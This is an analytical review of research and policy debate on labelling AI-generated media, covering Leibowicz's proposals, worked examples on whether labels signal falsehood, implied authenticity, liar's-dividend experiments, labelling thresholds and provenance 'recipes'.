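In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, written for the anti-misinformation group First Draft, Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether viewers can tell who applied a label and whether that was the right party to do it. Creators, platforms and outside checkers each have weaknesses as labelers.

Creators know the most about how they made something, and most platforms rely on them to disclose it, but even willing creators may not describe it well. LeeYouk and Karahalios gave 15 creators the same fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike and told them how it was made. The creators, who had no reason to deceive anyone, then chose the technique from a list. Nine chose "scene simulation". Two chose "visual enhancement", which makes an invented scene sound like a touched-up photograph, and one chose "audio cleanup", although the picture had no sound.

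Platforms can label content automatically, but many users suspect them of bias. In the 2021 survey, both Democrats and Republicans rated independent fact-checkers and credentialed experts highest among the possible decision-makers, and elected officials lowest. But the differences were small, and Republicans on average disapproved of every option, so changing who applies the label may help only slightly.

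### What Leibowicz proposed in 2024

In a September 2024 article, Leibowicz asked companies to publish data on how labels affect their users. She also backed library-led media literacy and community-written labels.

The case for publishing data is the strongest of the three. At the March 2024 workshop that the Partnership on AI held with NIST, some people from industry said that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. If that's right, it should change policy, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing which labels the companies tested and how they measured harm. Companies have been selective before in what they publish about labels. Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle point to Facebook's statement in 2020 that 95% of the time, people who saw its warning labels didn't go on to view the content. Facebook gave no details of its method and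 didn't report whether people's beliefs changed.

Outsiders can test whether platforms label AI-generated content. According to LeeYouk and Karahalios, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded test files with standard AI signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and only 61% received a label. An audit like this can catch missing labels, but it can't show how users interpreted the labels that appeared. Leibowicz suggests gathering that information in a shared database modeled on the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. She doubts that voluntary promises will be enough to fill it. The main objection is privacy, since the most useful data is about how real people behave. Saltz and Leibowicz accept that platforms have to protect users' privacy.

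The argument for media literacy is that people who think "AI-generated" means "false" could learn otherwise. Leibowicz draws on 11 case studies that organisations such as OpenAI, TikTok and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation wrote about applying her organisation's guidelines. OpenAI's researchers, for example, worried that the public and policymakers might place too much confidence in signals of an image's authenticity. The case studies are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they don't test whether teaching works, and Leibowicz doesn't cite any trial of lessons in libraries.

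Lessons in spotting fakes by eye look unpromising. Mitrevska and colleagues note that Nightingale and Farid found such training helped very little with AI-generated faces. A later review, however, found that some kinds of training do improve detection. Explaining what a label does and doesn't mean is a more modest goal and seems more achievable. It might also suit the interviewees who objected to labels because they wanted to judge for themselves.

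Leibowicz prefers libraries to platforms as teachers because people already trust them. But in her own survey, people who distrusted one institution tended to distrust the others too, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.67, so using libraries may not win over people who distrust platforms. The survey didn't cover libraries, though, and they may be an exception.

Leibowicz's main example of community-written labels is Community Notes, the crowdsourced corrections on X (formerly Twitter). By 2024, more than 100,000 users could write or rate notes, and X shows a note only if enough raters with different political views agree on it. Unlike an AI label, a note can address whether a claim is true as well as whether AI was involved. Leibowicz cites some evidence that notes on health and science are accurate. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, Meta uses X's algorithm for its own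 notes, and TikTok has launched a similar system called Footnotes. This adoption shows that the idea is practical, but not that it changes what people believe.

Her earlier research offers only weak support for the idea that people want crowdsourced notes. At the end of the diary study, participants sketched improvements to their platforms. Three of the 23 proposed crowdsourcing, while nine asked for better fact-checks. Requiring agreement across political lines should make notes harder to dismiss as partisan. But reaching agreement takes time, and the Pentagon hoax left little. On the most divisive posts, people may never agree.

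## Whether knowing that AI was used helps people judge what is true

Even a label that everyone understands may not help people tell fact from fabrication. In her MIT Technology Review op-ed, Leibowicz warns against treating how content was made as "a proxy for what we really care about", which is whether its claim is true.

### When AI use is evidence about truth

An AI label helps people judge what is true only if AI content and other content mislead at different rates. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts. AI helped make 300 of them, and 30 of those mislead. Of the other 700, 70 mislead. Both rates are 10%, so knowing that a post used AI doesn't help someone decide whether to believe it. If 60 of the AI posts misled, the label would be a reason for caution, but four out of five labelled posts would still not be misleading.

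In practice platforms label only some AI posts, so the comparison that matters is between labelled and unlabelled posts. Suppose half of the 300 AI posts get a label, and 30 of the 300 mislead as before. The result depends on which half it is:

| AI posts that get a label | Misleading posts among the 150 labelled | Misleading posts among the 850 unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 15 (10%) | 85 (10%) |
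| Only honest ones | 0 (0%) | 100 (about 12%) |
| All 30 misleading ones and 120 honest ones | 30 (20%) | 70 (about 8%) |

If deceptive people avoid AI labels and honest people accept them, a label is a sign of honesty, and viewers are wrong to distrust a post because it has one. A platform could make the label a useful warning by applying it mainly to misleading posts, but it would first have to identify them.

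The real rates probably vary by topic and over time. Some of the people Leibowicz interviewed for *Regulating Reality* said that harmful uses of AI media arrive before most beneficial ones, because a scam doesn't need the technology to work perfectly. If they're right, AI use will become a less reliable warning sign as more people use AI for ordinary work.

A picture is often the main evidence for a claim, so the average rate isn't all that matters. One of Leibowicz's industry interviewees said that people take a photo as a representation of reality, whereas text always passes on information from somewhere else. If someone believes the Pentagon is on fire only because of a picture, learning that AI generated the picture removes their reason to believe it, and a sensible viewer would go back to thinking a fire was unlikely. Leibowicz's objection is therefore much weaker for pictures presented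 as records of an event than for illustrations, essays or jokes. The op-ed doesn't draw this distinction, even though its opening example is a picture of the first kind.

### Doubting real content and believing unlabelled fakes

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. People might become suspicious enough to dismiss real photographs as AI-generated, which is the worry behind Leibowicz's sixth question. They might also assume that anything without a label is real, an inference called implied authenticity, and so believe unlabelled fakes. It's hard to reduce both errors at once, because telling people to be wary of unlabelled pictures would protect them from some fakes but also make them doubt more real photographs.

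In the invented feed, 150 of the 850 unlabelled posts are AI-made, so someone who takes a missing label to mean "no AI" is wrong about more than one in six of them.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested some of these side effects. Unlike Wittenberg and colleagues, they included true claims and human-made images, so they could see how labels affected the rest of the feed. Labels made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

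These results are good evidence that people use AI labels as a proxy for truth, but they don't quite match either of the two harms. The unlabelled images were human-made, so participants were right to think that AI hadn't made them. Their mistake was to treat this as evidence for the claim, when someone can easily put a false caption on a real photo. The true claims that lost credibility came with AI-generated pictures, whereas Leibowicz is worried about real pictures.

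*Drowning in AI Slop* cites research in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label, which is implied authenticity in the strict sense. Fact-checkers' warnings can have a similar effect. Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false stories carry a warning, people trust unmarked stories more because they assume somebody has checked them.

The evidence that people come to doubt real content also comes mostly from studies of warnings. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two studies in which warnings about deepfake videos made viewers more sceptical of real and fake videos alike, because they couldn't tell them apart. Hoes and colleagues tested three ways of countering misinformation and found that they also made people more suspicious of authentic information. A neutral AI label is milder than a warning and may raise less suspicion of real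 content.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of UK adults read a text, which was labelled as AI-generated for half of them. The label made people think the text was less accurate but had limited broader effects. This is some evidence against Leibowicz's fear of a general loss of trust, but the experiment tested only one label on one text, so it can't show the effects of years of labelling.

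### The liar's dividend

Leibowicz calls the general loss of trust the "liar's dividend". Chesney and Citron (2019), the law professors who coined the term, use it more narrowly in *Deep Fakes* for what a liar gains by calling a genuine recording a deepfake to escape blame for something they said or did. This benefit grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because people who know that video can be faked are more willing to believe that a particular video was faked.

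Leibowicz's version of the argument can apply even when nobody lies. Chesney and Citron also worry about general distrust, but they treat it as a condition that helps liars succeed. A politician can benefit from a lie even if nobody's general trust changes, so evidence that such lies work doesn't by itself support Leibowicz's version.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found roughly this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the false claim stressed how hard it is to know what's true, and another blamed political opponents.

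When people had read about the scandal, the lie raised support for the politician by about 0.17 standard deviations if it stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 if it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The lie even won some support from people in the other party.

Dismissing a real scandal as fake mostly failed to help politicians when people had watched the scandal on video. Only one of four comparisons showed a clear gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for a politician who blamed opponents in November 2022. The liar's dividend, the benefit of such false denials, was therefore largest for written stories, although Chesney and Citron had proposed the idea with video and audio in mind.

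The result for video may not have lasted. All the data is from before realistic video generators were widely available, and awareness of deepfakes was already growing. In February 2021, 22% of participants hadn't heard of them, compared with 8% in a sample from a different survey company in November 2022. If Chesney and Citron are right about how the liar's dividend works, liars should now find it easier to dismiss real video as fake.

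Schiff and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the media. Trust was not significantly different after a false claim than after silence. In a separate experiment, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but it was also lower after a simple denial than after an apology. The researchers suggest that apologies may have raised trust by confirming what the media had reported. Their studies therefore provide good evidence for the dividend as Chesney and Citron define it, but little evidence for the general collapse of trust that Leibowicz describes. However, trust was already low, and repeated lies might do more harm than a single one.

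None of these experiments included an AI label, so they can't show whether labels make the liar's dividend larger. Labels remind people that fakes exist, which should help liars. But if nearly every video generator added a durable mark, a politician who called a real video fake would have to explain why it had no mark. For now that's easy, because the politician can say the video came from a tool that doesn't add marks.

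### How much AI use should count

Leibowicz asks whether every use of AI needs a label, partly because she fears the liar's dividend. Her example is the iPhone's portrait mode, which uses AI techniques to take pictures. Few people would feel deceived by a blurred background behind a friend's face.

Labelling every such use would do little to help people identify misleading posts if almost every post carried a label. Suppose AI had touched 950 of the 1,000 posts in the invented feed, and all 950 were labelled. Even if they included all 100 misleading posts, only 10.5% of labelled posts would be misleading, compared with 10% of the whole feed. Many of Leibowicz's interviewees expected that all content would soon contain some AI elements.

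In 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts when it found industry-standard signals of AI use in the file. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is fairer to photographers because it doesn't suggest that AI made the whole picture. But it's vaguer, since it can apply to both a retouched wedding photo and a fabricated image of an explosion, and viewers have to click to find out more.

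Labeling content only when it contains more than a minimum amount of AI-generated material wouldn't solve the problem either. Leibowicz has pointed out that a single generated word can mislead. Someone could reverse the meaning of a politician's recorded promise by inserting "not". Portrait mode, by contrast, can alter much of a picture without changing what anyone believes about it. A better test is whether the change would alter what a reasonable viewer thinks happened, but software can't easily apply that test, and people will disagree about the answer.

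EU law comes closer to this test than a simple "AI or not" rule does. Sekwenz (2026) explains in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that AI-generated or manipulated content counts as a deepfake only if it resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Colour correction, noise reduction and automatic subtitles may therefore need no visible label. The March 2026 draft of the EU's Code also had separate icons for content that AI generated entirely and content that it modified. Sekwenz argues this still leaves difficult cases, such as beauty filters, extended backgrounds and face swaps.

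Technology companies have an interest in a high threshold for labeling AI use, because it leaves them less to label. The industry group CCIA (2025) reported on a study by Joan Barata that would exempt spell checkers, image resizing, cropping and common audio edits. Most of these exemptions seem sensible, since labels on spell-checked text would be absurd. But cropping can remove the detail that explains a picture, and many participants in Leibowicz's diary study named it among the most harmful practices. Exempting it is reasonable only because an AI label would not address that kind of deception.

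### Labels as recipes

*Regulating Reality* is Leibowicz's most detailed attempt to work out what should replace the "AI or not" label. She posted it as a preprint in 2025, and a version appeared in the journal Policy & Internet in 2026. She interviewed 23 people for an hour each. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part in the Partnership on AI's work on guidelines for synthetic media, its oversight of a Facebook competition to build deepfake detectors, or both. Seven of these worked in industry, three in civil society and three in the media. The other ten were policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe.

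The interviewees broadly agreed with the op-ed. They saw misrepresentation as the main problem and thought the use of AI was a poor guide to it. One policymaker said asking whether something is synthetic "forces people to think in a false binary", when the useful question is whether to trust it. An industry interviewee said that with so much hype about AI, "people just want to see that you've labeled it."

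Still, most wanted to reform labels rather than abandon them. They favoured explaining what kind of change someone had made, how large it was and what effect it had. They also wanted context for all media, not only AI media. One suggested separating automatic changes, which happen as files move around the internet, from changes a person chose to make. Another suggested borrowing newsrooms' standards for deciding which edits are material. A policymaker thought the creator's identity mattered "more than anything" and that labels neglected it.

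One interviewee made the comparison with a "recipe," which Leibowicz adopts in her discussion. A recipe would list the steps that produced a picture, some involving AI and some not, so viewers could judge the whole process. This would solve Meta's problem with retouched photographs. It would also help when the list includes the misleading step, such as inserting a word.

Even a detailed account of how content was made doesn't tell people whether it is true. For example, an accurate account of how a real photo was made would reveal nothing wrong, even if the caption was false. Interviewees also acknowledged that, according to audience research, people don't care much about the details of edits and want to know whether something is true. The interviewees wanted disclosures to be both simple and detailed, which will be hard to achieve. Research on detailed disclosures suggests that the extra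 information can also mislead people.

The study is good evidence of what people who write the rules think, but it doesn't show that telling viewers how content was made helps them judge what is true. Leibowicz didn't interview ordinary viewers or test a label. All her interviewees came from organisations she had worked with or from Western policymaking, and most had already chosen to work with the Partnership on AI. Several other people declined to take part because of their employers' restrictions.

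Leibowicz's own involvement is a further limitation. She led both projects, drew her interview questions from themes she had identified there, and knew many of the interviewees professionally. She discloses this and argues that people were more forthright with her because she works in the field. That's plausible, and some of their remarks about corporate self-interest are blunt. But their agreement with her earlier views isn't very strong independent evidence for those views.

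### Why platforms might still prefer neutral labels

A serious argument for labels that state only how content was made is that they spare platforms from ruling on what's true. Leibowicz calls this "understandable, albeit limited", and her interviewees also recognised the tension between what audiences want and what platforms are willing to judge.

A platform can often establish that a file carries an AI generator's mark, but checking a claim about a war may take days, and some claims will remain in dispute. Many users also don't want platforms to decide what is true. The case against labels that judge truth is stronger when a government requires them. Chesney and Citron, discussing a ban on deepfakes, quote the legal scholar James Weinstein's warning against trusting officials to decide which claims are true in ideological debates. A law requiring a "misleading" label would raise the same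 problem.

Viewers don't treat the labels as neutral, which weakens this argument. People in the UK experiment thought a text was less accurate when it had an AI label, so a platform that adds one affects what people believe without having checked the text's accuracy. The platform also makes a judgment when it decides which uses of AI to label. It is more honest about this if the label warns of possible deception, but somebody has to decide which posts get the warning.

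Platforms already make many decisions about content. Sekwenz examined the EU database where they explain their restrictions and found about 153 million entries for synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. Roughly 130 million were removals, 19 million were demotions, and 1.4 million, or less than 1%, were labels. These figures make it harder to argue that platforms can stay out of judging content. However, they don't show that platforms acted because the content was synthetic, and platforms may label much more than they report there.

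### How others have responded

Few people seem to have replied to the op-ed directly. Northwest Education's *Watermarking AI-Generated Content Will Not Guarantee Trust* only briefly summarizes it. Tom's Guide's *Will digital watermarking save the world from fake news?* mentions "one recent MIT report" that recommends watermarks. If that refers to Leibowicz's article, it gets her emphasis wrong.

Others reached similar conclusions separately. Scientific American reported a consensus among experts that watermarking alone wouldn't manage misinformation, prevent fraud or restore trust. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argued that labelling content as AI-generated provides no information about whether it is true, stigmatises legitimate uses of AI and encourages misplaced trust in unlabelled content. They want creators to be open about how they worked, which resembles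 the recipe idea.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, starts from much the same premises as Leibowicz but reaches a different conclusion. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, Lisinska and Castro (2024) oppose any requirement to label all AI content. Besides raising technical objections, they argue that the labels create a false divide, which may lead readers to reject an accurate report because AI wrote it and trust a biased article because a person did. Lisinska adds in a separate article, *Why Watermarking Text Fails to Stop Misinformation and Plagiarism*, that much false information doesn't come from AI.

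Their main text doesn't mention Leibowicz, so it's best read as an independent position. She cites one of their articles, *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024), in the *Regulating Reality* preprint, but only to describe the law.

Lisinska and Castro point out that some deepfakes do harm even when nobody believes them. A fake sexual image can humiliate its victim even if it is labeled "AI-generated". They therefore want laws aimed at particular harms, including rules against fake sexual images and a requirement that political campaigns disclose materially deceptive media, whether or not AI was used to make it. These laws fit the proxy objection well because they apply to the deception or abuse instead of the tool. But they require someone to decide what's deceptive, which is the judgment that neutral labels were meant to avoid.

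For everything else, they recommend voluntary provenance records on all content, human or AI-made, along with media literacy campaigns. They reason that a missing label is dangerous on harmful content, because people may believe the content, but does little damage on safe content. That seems too optimistic, because people may come to distrust content without provenance records. If someone filmed police violence and removed the record for safety, an official could cite the missing record to deny the violence.
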